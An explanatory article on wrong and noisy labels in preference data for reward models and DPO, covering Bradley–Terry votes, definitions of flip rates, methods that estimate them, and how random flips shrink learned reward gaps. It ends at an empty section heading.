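# Noisy and Mislabeled Comparisons in Reward Modeling and Preference Optimization

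## Preference labels, the models trained on them, and what counts as a wrong label

Preference tuning is one of the last stages in making a language model. A developer samples two responses to the same prompt from a model that already writes fluent text, then asks a person or another model which is better. Training on many thousands of these judgments makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) scaled up learning from comparisons to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Language model developers adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

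Each unit of data is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses. A rater marks one response as chosen ($y_w$, for winner) and the other as rejected ($y_l$, for loser). Some of these labels are wrong, and standard training methods treat them like all the others. Counting the wrong labels requires a definition of a correct one, which is one reason published estimates for real datasets differ so widely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preferences are not ground truth in the way labels in a mathematical dataset are. Instructions, time pressure and cultural habits influence raters, and two reasonable people may disagree about the same pair. The assumptions that training makes about such disagreement come from a statistical model published in 1952.

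### Scores, margins and the two losses

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described paired comparisons by means of hidden scores. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rewards of two responses, numbers that stand for how good each one is as an answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model sets the chance that a rater prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

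Suppose two summaries of the same forum post, A and B, have rewards 1.85 and 1.00. The gap is 0.85 and $\sigma(0.85)$ is about 0.70, so about seven raters in ten should pick A. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves this prediction unchanged, because it depends only on the gap. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%, a gap of 4.6 gives about 99%, and no finite gap gives 100%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

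A reward model is a network that learns such scores from preference pairs. Developers often build it from the language model itself, with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, training lowers the loss

$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

where $m$ is the margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. If the network currently puts A 0.85 above B and the label favours A, the loss is 0.36. If the label favours B, the margin is −0.85 and the loss is 1.21. The slope of the loss, $\sigma(-m)$ in size, measures how hard the pair pulls on the margin: 0.30 when the label agrees with the network and 0.70 when it contradicts it.

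Suppose a hundred raters vote on this pair, seventy for A and thirty for B. At a gap of 0.85, each vote for A pulls towards a wider gap with strength 0.30, and each vote for B pulls towards a narrower one with strength 0.70. Both sides total 21, so training settles at 0.85, the gap that produced the votes. Without the thirty votes for B, the gap would keep widening.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without the separate reward model. RLHF looks for a policy (the language model under training) that earns high reward while staying close to a frozen reference model. Formally, it maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has a known solution:

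$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ there to make the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a margin that anyone can compute from the two language models:

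$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

The DPO loss is again $-\log\sigma(m)$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has raised the chosen summary's log-probability from −120 to −115 and lowered the rejected one's from −118 to −121.5. The log-ratios are +5 and −3.5, their difference is 8.5, and the margin is 0.85, with a loss of 0.36 as before. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same changes would give a margin of 4.25, so a DPO margin means little unless its $\beta$ is also reported.

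Researchers mostly measure whether tuning helped by reporting a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The win rate depends on both the opponent and the judge. Rafailov and colleagues reported a win rate of roughly 61% for DPO summaries of Reddit posts against human-written summaries, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. When they instead compared DPO with a model tuned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, human raters preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time with a prompt that asked about concision and 47% with a simpler prompt, so whether DPO beat PPO depended on the judge and its prompt.

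### Four things that go by the name of noise

The thirty raters who picked B did not mislabel the comparison. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that some raters will pick B, and training without their votes would overstate the reward gap between the two summaries. Many papers call such votes noise because they favour the response with the lower reward, but "minority votes" is a better name.

An added flip is an error on top of the Bradley–Terry noise, as when a rater means A but presses the key for B, a rater misreads the prompt, or a script swaps two columns. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a vote for the worse response falls towards zero as the gap between the responses grows, but the chance of an added flip does not. Christiano and colleagues (2017) allowed for such errors by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Since a random answer is right half the time,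 this amounts to a flip rate of 5% and caps the predicted agreement at 95%, even on the most lopsided pair. In *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a robotics benchmark with simulated raters, the algorithm for the simulated teacher draws a vote from Bradley–Terry and then reverses it with probability $\varepsilon$.

Both stages also occur alone. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, again a robotics paper, contrast a "stochastic" teacher, who votes by Bradley–Terry and never slips, with a "mistaken" teacher, who always knows the better option but reverses the label with a fixed probability. The stochastic teacher is unbiased and noisy on close pairs. The mistaken teacher corrupts easy and hard pairs alike. For a flip rate of 10%, the formulas above give these shares of labels that favour the worse response:

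| Reward gap | Stochastic teacher | Mistaken teacher | Bradley–Terry vote, then 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 10% | 46% |
| 0.85 | 30% | 10% | 34% |
| 2.2 | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 10% | 11% |

Flips barely change the error rate on close pairs, but they make up nearly all of the error on lopsided pairs. Cao and colleagues write that the mistaken teacher "injects labels that no reward function can explain", and an example with three responses shows this. Let A be better than B and B better than C, with a 10% error on each pair. To match the error on A against B and on B against C, Bradley–Terry needs a score gap of 2.2 for each pair. The gap between A and C is then 4.4, which predicts an error of about 1% instead of the teacher's 10%, so no choice of scores can match all three error rates.

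The Bradley–Terry model also has no outcome for ties. When an interface forces a choice between two equally good responses, the label is random, but the dataset stores it in the same format as a firm judgment. Christiano and colleagues let their raters declare a tie, which they recorded as half a vote for each side, and they dropped pairs that a rater could not compare at all. In 1970, Davidson extended Bradley–Terry with a tie outcome whose probability is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. If his parameter is set so that evenly matched responses tie half the time, about 48% of raters would still declare a tie at a gap of 0.85, which a forced choice would not record, and the rest would split 70 to 30 as before.

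Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested the effect of treating near-ties as wins in DPO. They had a seven-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one labeled the winner. Adding the tied pairs lowered translation quality at nearly every distance from the reference model and kept the tuned model closer to that reference. This may be because the correct margin for a true tie is zero, but at zero each label still produces a gradient of magnitude 0.5 in a random direction. Two opposite labels would cancel, but most pairs get only one. Developers often discard such pairs, as Chen and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3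 team did. They instead added the tie outcome to the DPO loss, after which the tied pairs no longer lowered quality in this way.

Some raters judge carefully and consistently but apply a different standard from the one the developer had in mind. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in human-labelled preference datasets into ten categories. Most came from prompts that underspecify the task or from differences in response style, and they concluded that reward modelling is mistaken to treat disagreement as simple noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) still lists annotator fatigue, subjectivity and ambiguity together as causes of "annotation errors". Fatigue does produce flipped labels, but subjectivity produces votes that are correct by the rater's own standard, and ambiguity can produce either such votes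 or random ones.

Raters with different standards can produce exactly the vote split that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Suppose seven of ten raters value brevity and always pick A, while the other three value detail and always pick B. The reward model learns a gap of 0.85 from the 70–30 split, but that gap describes none of the ten raters. Only asking the same rater repeatedly would distinguish the two cases, because a Bradley–Terry rater sometimes changes her answer and these ten never do. A developer who wants accurate answers can still reasonably count some votes based on a different standard as errors, such as those of the labeller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong.

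### One dataset, two noise rates

In the earlier example, 70% of careful raters prefer A to B. Suppose the dataset's only label for that pair is a vote for B. Under the Bradley–Terry reading, the label is not flipped, because it correctly records a vote that the model gives a 30% probability. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) uses the other reading. It treats the scores of a gold reward model as the truth and calls a label noisy when it favors the response with the lower score. Here A scores higher than B, so the vote for B is noise.

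Each reading yields a rate for the whole dataset. The flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of labels that report the reverse of the vote the rater meant to cast. The share of labels that point against the gold reward needs its own name, and "mismatch rate", written $\eta$, will do. A label ends up on the wrong side of the gold reward in one of two ways: a minority vote arrives intact, or a majority vote arrives reversed. With $q$ for the average share of minority votes and flips that strike every pair with equal probability,

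$$\eta = q(1-\varepsilon) + (1-q)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q.$$

When no labels are flipped, $\eta$ equals $q$, which can be large. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulates 300,000 comparisons with labels drawn from Bradley–Terry and no further corruption. The flip rate is zero, but 33.6% of the labels differ from their noiseless counterparts. Reversing a random 10% of the labels would raise this mismatch rate only to 36.9%. A mismatch rate of 34% could come equally from a 10% flip rate on pairs that split 70 to 30 or from a 34% flip rate on pairs about which nobody honestly disagrees.

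The mismatch rate also depends on the scale of the rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) divides every reward gap by a temperature $T$ before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. A simulated rater who labels a pair correctly 90% of the time at $T=1$ is correct only 75% of the time at $T=2$. Doubling the temperature is equivalent to halving every gap, so it is impossible to tell from votes alone whether a rater is erratic but sees large differences or is steady but sees small ones.

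Gao and colleagues raised the temperature of a simulated rater until labels on 1,000 sampled pairs reached a target noise rate. On Reddit summaries, a temperature of 0.9 gave 20% noise and 1.25 gave 25%. On helpfulness dialogues, 0.75 gave 25% and 1.06 gave 30%. Plain Bradley–Terry corresponds to a temperature of 1, so a rater who followed it exactly would have a noise rate between 20% and 25% on the summaries and between 25% and 30% on the dialogues, without ever entering a label by mistake. These figures illustrate the definition and do not measure human raters, because the gold model's scores may not be on the scale on which people actually vote.

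Both readings are defensible. Where a question has a correct answer, a vote for the incorrect response is an error however many raters cast it, so the gold-reward reading fits. That reading also matches how Gao and colleagues compute win rates, where a response wins if the gold reward scores it above one from the model before preference tuning. They add that DPO comes close to the best policy if there is enough data and every label agrees with the gold reward's direction. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues instead assumes that labels are sampled from the Bradley–Terry distribution, so minority votes belong in the data. If the thirty votes for B among the hundred are changed to votes for A, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no finite minimum. The changed labels still show which response is better, but no longer by how much. The damage in practice is likely smaller than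 in this simple case, because training runs stop and similar pairs with opposite labels limit the margins.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on how well one can tell a flipped label from a faithful one. When the true gap $d$ is known and the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test on a single vote errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 30% at a gap of 0.85 and 1% at 4.6. Close pairs remain hard to judge under more realistic odds. If 10% of Bradley–Terry votes are flipped, a label against the better response is a flip in about one case in five at a gap of 0.85, in half the cases at 2.2, and in more than nine cases in ten at 4.6.

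The definition of a wrong label therefore determines which arguments an error rate can support. An analysis of how random flips affect a reward model needs $\varepsilon$, with Bradley–Terry votes counted as clean. Loss correction also takes $\varepsilon$ as an input, and entering the wrong rate does real harm. If 70% of the observed votes favor A, removing the effect of a flip rate $\varepsilon$ gives a corrected share of $(0.70-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If the true flip rate is zero but someone enters the mismatch rate of 30%, the corrected share is $0.40/0.40$, or 100%, so the method turns a 70–30 split into a certainty. Experiments that score labels against a gold reward model report $\eta$. Experiments that reverse a share of existing human labels add flips at a rate $\varepsilon$ to whatever errors the dataset already had. Disagreement between two raters, or between a rater and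 an expert, mixes minority votes, flips, coin tosses on ties and differing standards in unknown proportions, so its rate cannot be used as $\varepsilon$ without further assumptions.

Some methods cap, down-weight or delete the pairs whose labels a trained model contradicts. They can start without an estimate of the flip rate, but for each pair it is still unclear whether the label is wrong. A contradicted label is probably flipped when one response is clearly better, but when the two are close it is more often an honest minority vote. If raters hold different standards, that vote may be the only record of what some of them wanted.

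## How flip rates are estimated when no correct answers exist

A preference dataset stores one label per pair and has no answer key, so researchers estimate its flip rate by comparing the labels with a second rater's labels, a model's choices, or a statistical fit in which the flip rate is one of the unknowns. Each method counts disagreements and needs an assumption to convert disagreements into errors. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human choices between two assistant replies, published estimates range from about 25% to 39%.

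### Agreement between two raters

Suppose that one response in every pair is right, and that two raters each report the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

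If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, the estimated flip rate is about 0.16, and if they agree on 63%, it is about 0.25. The flip rate is smaller than the disagreement rate because an error by either rater can cause a disagreement. Only a sample of the pairs needs a second label. With 1,000 double-labeled pairs and 63% agreement, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.5 percentage points. The estimate becomes unstable as agreement approaches 50%, and below 50% the equation has no solution.

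The formula's weakest assumption is that one response in each pair is right. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are near-ties, half are obvious, and the raters make no accidental errors. They split at random on the near-ties and always agree on the obvious pairs, so they agree on 75% of the data, and the formula estimates a flip rate of 15%. The true flip rate is zero, and the mismatch rate, which is the share of labels that favor the worse response, however small the difference, is 25%. The formula recovers the mismatch rate when every pair splits in the same proportion and underestimates it when some pairs are harder than others.

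Errors that raters share push the estimate down much further. Suppose that on 10% of pairs a fluent but false answer fools every rater, and that on the other pairs each rater errs 5% of the time. Each rater is then wrong on 14.5% of pairs. But fooled raters agree with each other, so the agreement rate is about 91% and the formula gives an error rate of about 4.5%. Written guidelines and training, which developers use to raise agreement, can therefore make a dataset look cleaner without making it more accurate.

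The formula also assumes that the two raters are equally good. If they have different error rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, they disagree with probability $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 - 2\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$, which equals $\varepsilon_1$ when the second rater is an expert who never errs. A disagreement rate of 37% thus implies a flip rate of 37% if the second rater is such an expert, and about 25% if the two raters are equally good.

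A third rater removes this ambiguity. Write $c_{12} = 2a_{12} - 1$ for raters 1 and 2, and likewise for the other two combinations. Then

$$(1-2\varepsilon_1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

If three raters label the same pairs and their pairwise agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, their estimated error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. Methods that estimate each rater's reliability by expectation–maximization use the same idea. Both approaches assume that errors are independent and that each pair has one right answer. They also need several labels per pair, which few public datasets keep.

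### Where the "20–40%" comes from

Gao and colleagues state in their abstract that 20–40% of the preference pairs used to tune language models are noisy, a range that other writers often repeat. They base it on disagreement rates compiled from other papers. These rates cover human raters, trained reward models, and language models that act as judges, which they list under "Constitutional AI", after Anthropic's method of judging by written principles.

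| Labeler under test | Data | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | MT-Bench, test questions for chatbots | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Reddit summaries | 22% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena, votes by visitors to a website | 22–36% |
| AI judges | HH-RLHF | 28–30% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21–27% |
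| Reward models | SHP, preferences inferred from Reddit votes | 26% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |
| Reward models | WebGPT, answers written with web search | 35% |

Only the top row evaluates human raters. In the other rows, a model chooses between the responses, and its choice is generally compared with the human label. The 26% for SHP means that a reward model disagreed with the label in about a quarter of the pairs, which the compilation counts as noise in the model's preferences. The range is therefore not an error rate for human-labeled data, since the disagreements may be the model's mistakes.

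The error rate implied by the top row depends on how accurate the reference labels are. Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts. If the reference labels are perfect, the crowd workers' error rate is 19–37%. If the labels come from someone who errs as often as the crowd workers, the same disagreement implies an error rate of 11–25%.

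These figures do put an upper bound on the flip rate. Suppose labels flip at random with rate $\varepsilon$ below one half, and a judge picks the truly better response with probability $c$. The judge matches the label with probability $c(1-\varepsilon) + (1-c)\varepsilon$, which never exceeds $1-\varepsilon$. The judge's rate of disagreement with the labels therefore cannot be lower than the flip rate, apart from sampling error. If the tested pairs were typical of their datasets, the flip rate is at most about 21% in the Reddit summaries, 26% in SHP and 28% in HH-RLHF.

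The disagreement rate between a judge and the labels gives a lower bound of zero on the flip rate. A disagreement rate of 26% fits perfect labels with a judge who errs 26% of the time and 10% flips with a judge who errs 20% of the time equally well. The upper bound holds only for random flips, because a reward model trained on these raters' labels can learn that they favor long answers, and its choices will then match their mistakes.

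Disagreement is easily described as "mislabeling" when later papers cite the figures. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, write that HH-RLHF reportedly contains over 25% "inconsistent feedback", citing three earlier papers. They then model noise as label flips and describe what they find in the dataset as mislabels. The field's terminology encourages this confusion. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, list annotator disagreement, ambiguity in hard pairs and labeling errors as separate sources of noise, but their formal model defines a "flip probability" that, in one of its two settings, is the Bradley–Terry chance of a vote for the worse response. At a reward gap of 0.85 and with their uncertainty parameter set to 1, that probability is 30%, even with no labeling errors.

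### Samples that a classifier contradicts

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports the widest spread of estimates: 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% for HelpSteer, 6.09% for UltraFeedback, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP. It uses Cleanlab, an open-source library for finding label errors. Cleanlab compares each sample's label with the probabilities predicted by a classifier, preferably one not trained on that sample, and flags the sample if the classifier confidently contradicts the label. The estimated noise ratio is the share of samples flagged, which for HH-RLHF was 125,334 of 321,600. The paper calls the flagged samples potentially noisy and does not report a human check of them.

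The low and high figures probably measure different things, and it is doubtful that any of them measures flips. The paper trains reward models on single responses, each with its own score. The scores are helpfulness from 0 to 4 for HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall rating from 1 to 10 for UltraFeedback, and severity of harm from 0 to 3 for PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper splits each scale at the median and labels responses above it positive, so a wrong label means a response is on the wrong side of the median. Two responses above the median get the same label, regardless of which would win a comparison.

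A low estimated flip rate also shows only that the classifier could predict the labels. UltraFeedback's scores all come from GPT-4. If GPT-4 consistently overrates polished answers, a classifier trained on its scores will learn to do the same, and Cleanlab won't flag those errors.

HH-RLHF contains only pairs, with no ratings to split. Its 321,600 samples are almost exactly twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues count, which suggests that each response became its own sample, positive if the rater chose it and negative otherwise. If so, the classifier had to predict whether a response was chosen without seeing the one it was compared with. Even perfect labels would then produce many contradictions.

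Rank all the responses in a pool from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), pair them at random, and always label the better one as chosen. A response at rank $u$ beats a share $u$ of its possible rivals, so it carries the label "chosen" with probability $u$. The best possible classifier of single responses predicts "chosen" whenever $u$ is above one half. It contradicts the label with probability $\min(u, 1-u)$, which averages

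$$\int_0^1 \min(u,\,1-u)\,du = \frac14.$$

The classifier contradicts a quarter of the labels even though all of them are correct. Cleanlab applies a confidence threshold, so its count would be lower in this ideal case. Real data are harder because two replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. Both are often good if the question is easy or poor if it is hard, but one is still labeled better than the other. The less the classifier learns, the less its predictions are related to the labels, and the closer the estimated flip rate gets to 50%.

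The upper bound from the previous subsection supports this interpretation. If 47.77% of SHP's labels were random flips, no model could match more than about 52% of them, yet the reward model in Gao and colleagues' compilation matched about 74%. If 38.97% of HH-RLHF's labels were random flips, the ceiling would be 61%, yet AI judges matched 70–72%. The two largest figures therefore cannot be random flip rates, and more likely reflect how poorly a single response predicts the outcome of a comparison.

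The paper's method uses Cleanlab's estimated ratio to set the share of training data it leaves unmatched. On SHP, it would set aside nearly half of the samples. The paper's reward-model experiments do not test this case, because they use HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the three datasets with low estimates.

### Contamination as a fitted quantity

Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the flip rate as part of training. Their method, Hölder-DPO, is a variant of DPO in which pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model's predictions contribute almost no gradient. They treat the dataset as a mixture of clean and reversed pairs, and call the reversed share $\varepsilon$, assumed to be below one half, the contamination ratio. Since the reversed pairs have almost no influence on the fit, the model in effect matches only the clean pairs, which make up $1-\varepsilon$ of the data. They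 therefore multiply the model's probabilities by a free factor $\xi$ and solve for the value that fits best, which should be close to $1-\varepsilon$.

For a given model the best factor has a closed form. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the model assigns to the label of pair $i$, and an overline for the average over all pairs. Once the normalizing sums in their formula cancel, the estimate is

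$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\overline{p}\;\cdot\;\overline{p^{\gamma}}}{\overline{p^{\,1+\gamma}}},$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive setting, 2 by default, that controls how fast the loss discounts contradicted pairs. Suppose that the model gives every clean label the same high probability and every flipped label a probability near zero. Then the formula gives exactly the share of flipped labels, without a second rater or any verified data.

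The method's main assumption, which Fujisawa and colleagues call tail contamination, is that flipped pairs have negligible probability under the correct model. This is reasonable for pairs where one response is clearly better. On a close pair with a reward gap of 0.85, however, the correct model gives the label for the worse response a probability of 30%, whether that label is a flip or an honest minority vote. If every pair had that gap and no labels were flipped, the formula would still give a contamination ratio of 13.5%, even with a model that predicted the vote probabilities exactly.

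The product of the two averages in the formula's numerator never exceeds the average in the denominator, and equals it only when all the $p_i$ are the same. Any spread in the model's confidence therefore produces a positive estimate. For example, if the model gives half of the labels a probability of 0.55 and the other half 0.95, it agrees with every label, but the estimate is 12%. Every real preference dataset contains a mixture of close and lopsided pairs, which is enough to produce a positive estimate even when no labels are flipped.

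Fujisawa and colleagues tested the estimator on data with known flips. In one test a small language model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the gold reward model. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them, and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. The estimate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40% it also depended heavily on $\gamma$:

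| Setting $\gamma$ | Estimated rate (true rate 40%) | Share of flagged pairs that really were flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% |

A setting of 6 gave the estimate closest to the true flip rate, but choosing it required knowing that rate. A second test gave nearly perfect estimates on a curated version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4's answers replace low-quality responses, so the better response probably stands out more than in the original data. Both tests start from labels that follow a known order and include few of the honest minority votes found in a real dataset.

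On the original HH-RLHF with no added flips, the estimated flip rate using Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, was about 25%, the highest of the three datasets examined. Two errors bias this estimate in opposite directions. Close pairs and minority votes raise it, as in the examples above. The levelling-off lowers it, since in the film-review test the default setting gave 24% when the true rate was 40%. The estimate is close to other published figures for the dataset, such as the 28–30% from AI judges, but this is weak confirmation because both methods count labels that a model rates as unlikely.

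Fujisawa and colleagues found, among the examples the method removed, many prompts that a model should refuse but where both replies supplied the information. The rater then has to choose between two bad replies by some other standard, and different raters will choose differently. Such a label is unreliable, but reversing it would not make it correct.

### What one label can reveal

Even the best estimator cannot reliably identify individual flipped labels when the two responses are close in quality. Luo and colleagues proved that when the margin $d$ is known and a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, the lowest possible error in judging whether a single label was flipped is $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. The best rule trusts a label that favors the better response and treats any other label as flipped. It errs when the original vote favored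 the worse response, whether or not that vote was then flipped. Real methods will do worse at the same odds because they must estimate the margins from the same noisy labels.

Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder than finding one. Luo and colleagues prove that it is possible when all margins exceed the logarithm of the number of pairs by a fixed factor. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, so the logarithm is about 12. At that margin, roughly one honest rater in 160,000 would vote for the worse response. Conversely, if some fixed share of the pairs has margins below any constant limit, the chance of finding all the flips falls to zero as the dataset grows, whatever the method. Preference data always contain close pairs, so no method can reliably find all the wrong labels in a large dataset.

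Counting flips is easier than naming them, at least on paper. Take 10,000 pairs that all have a true margin of 1. Honest raters vote for the worse response 26.9% of the time. If 31.5% of the labels favor it, the excess implies a flip rate of

$$\frac{0.315-0.269}{1-2\times 0.269} \approx 0.10,$$

with a standard error of about one percentage point. The estimate is quite precise even though more than a quarter of the individual verdicts would be wrong.

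The estimate is no longer precise once the margins are uncertain. If the true margin is 0.78 instead of 1, honest votes alone produce 31.5%, and the estimated flip rate drops from 10% to zero. An error of about a fifth in the reward scale accounts for all the apparent flips. This is the temperature problem from the previous section, and it affects any method that takes its margins from a fitted model.

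A developer can estimate the flip rate $\varepsilon$ by planting very lopsided pairs among the ordinary ones, such as a correct answer next to gibberish. Nearly all the wrong labels on these pairs are flips, so their error rate is a direct estimate of $\varepsilon$. The estimate assumes that raters are as careless on hard pairs as on easy ones, which is doubtful because a tired rater can still spot gibberish.

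### Rates above one half

Random flips cannot push the share of wrong labels above 50%. A rater who always guesses is wrong half the time, and honest minority votes are by definition less than half of the votes on their pair. Yet in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report rates of 60% and 55% for two sets of human labels on a robot control task, in which a simulated hand has to turn a pen to a target position. They counted how often the human preference between two recorded movements contradicted the task's programmed reward, and concluded that the human labels are exceptionally noisy.

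Part of the excess over 50% may be chance. The human preference data for the pen task contain only 100 pairs. If each rate is based on 100 pairs, its standard error is about five percentage points, so 55% is consistent with random labeling and 60% is two standard errors above 50%. Random labels would still carry no information about the reward.

If the 60% flip rate is real, it needs an explanation other than carelessness. People who watch a short clip of a robot hand may judge how steadily it holds the pen, while the programmed reward depends on how close the pen is to its target. They would then prefer a clip with a firm grip even if that grip keeps the pen away from the target and earns a lower reward. Labels made this way can be perfectly consistent, and the 60% then measures how often the two standards disagree. Reversing every label would lower the rate to 40%, but the labels would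 no longer reflect what people preferred.

Yang and colleagues also corrupted labels in a different task, a simulated four-legged robot, and found that the performance of all the preference-based methods they compared dropped as the noise approached 50%. They take this as confirmation that label quality limits their results on the pen task. However, labels flipped at random half the time contain no signal, while labels that consistently contradict the reward in 60% of cases would lead a learner away from it. The scores on the pen task do not show which of these the human labels resemble. The new method scored 70 and 89 on the two sets, and an older preference-based method scored 76 and 75. A third method scored below 15 on both, so the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the labels, which all three shared.

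## What random flips do to a Bradley–Terry reward model

Symmetric noise is the simplest case to analyze. Raters vote as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and then each label flips with the same probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the pair. Given enough data, a reward model trained on these labels can usually still learn which of two responses is better, but it learns the wrong difference between their rewards. Whether these errors also distort the ranking depends on what the model can represent and how long it trains.

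### How flips compress the gaps

Write $\Delta$ for the true reward gap between responses A and B. Intact votes for A and reversed votes for B both enter the dataset as labels for A, so their combined share is

$$\tilde P = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,(1-\sigma(\Delta)) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

If nothing else constrains the model, the logistic loss settles on the gap that would produce $\tilde P$ without any flips:

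$$\tilde\Delta = \log\frac{\tilde P}{1-\tilde P} = \log\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{\Delta}+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon\, e^{\Delta}+1-\varepsilon}.$$

At a true gap of 2, for example, 88% of unflipped votes go to the better response. With 20% flips, the share falls to $0.2 + 0.6\times 0.88$, or about 73%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.99.

| True gap | Learned gap, 10% flips | Learned gap, 20% flips | Learned gap, 40% flips |
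|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, small gaps are multiplied by about $1-2\varepsilon$, which is 0.6 at 20% flips. Large gaps shrink much more, because the learned gap can never exceed $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ at 20% flips. At that rate, a fifth of the labels favor the worse response even if no honest rater prefers it, and a gap of 1.39 predicts exactly that share. A slightly wrong response and a gibberish one can then score almost equally far below a good answer. Rescaling the scores afterwards does not fix this. Dividing by 0.6 turns a learned gap of 0.30 into the true gap of 0.5, but it turns 1.32 into 2.2 when the true gap is 4.

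The direction of each preference survives. Subtracting one half from both sides of the first equation gives

$$\tilde P - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\right),$$

so at any flip rate below 50% the majority of labels on a pair still favors the better response. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, show why this matters for tuning. If a reward model ranks all responses in their true order, then the best policy under that reward model earns more true reward than the reference policy, however wrong the gaps are.

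The logistic loss recovers the exact probability of each preference, unlike the hinge loss and some other losses in the same paper. When labels are flipped, it recovers the probabilities of the flipped labels just as exactly.

### Why single scores no longer fit

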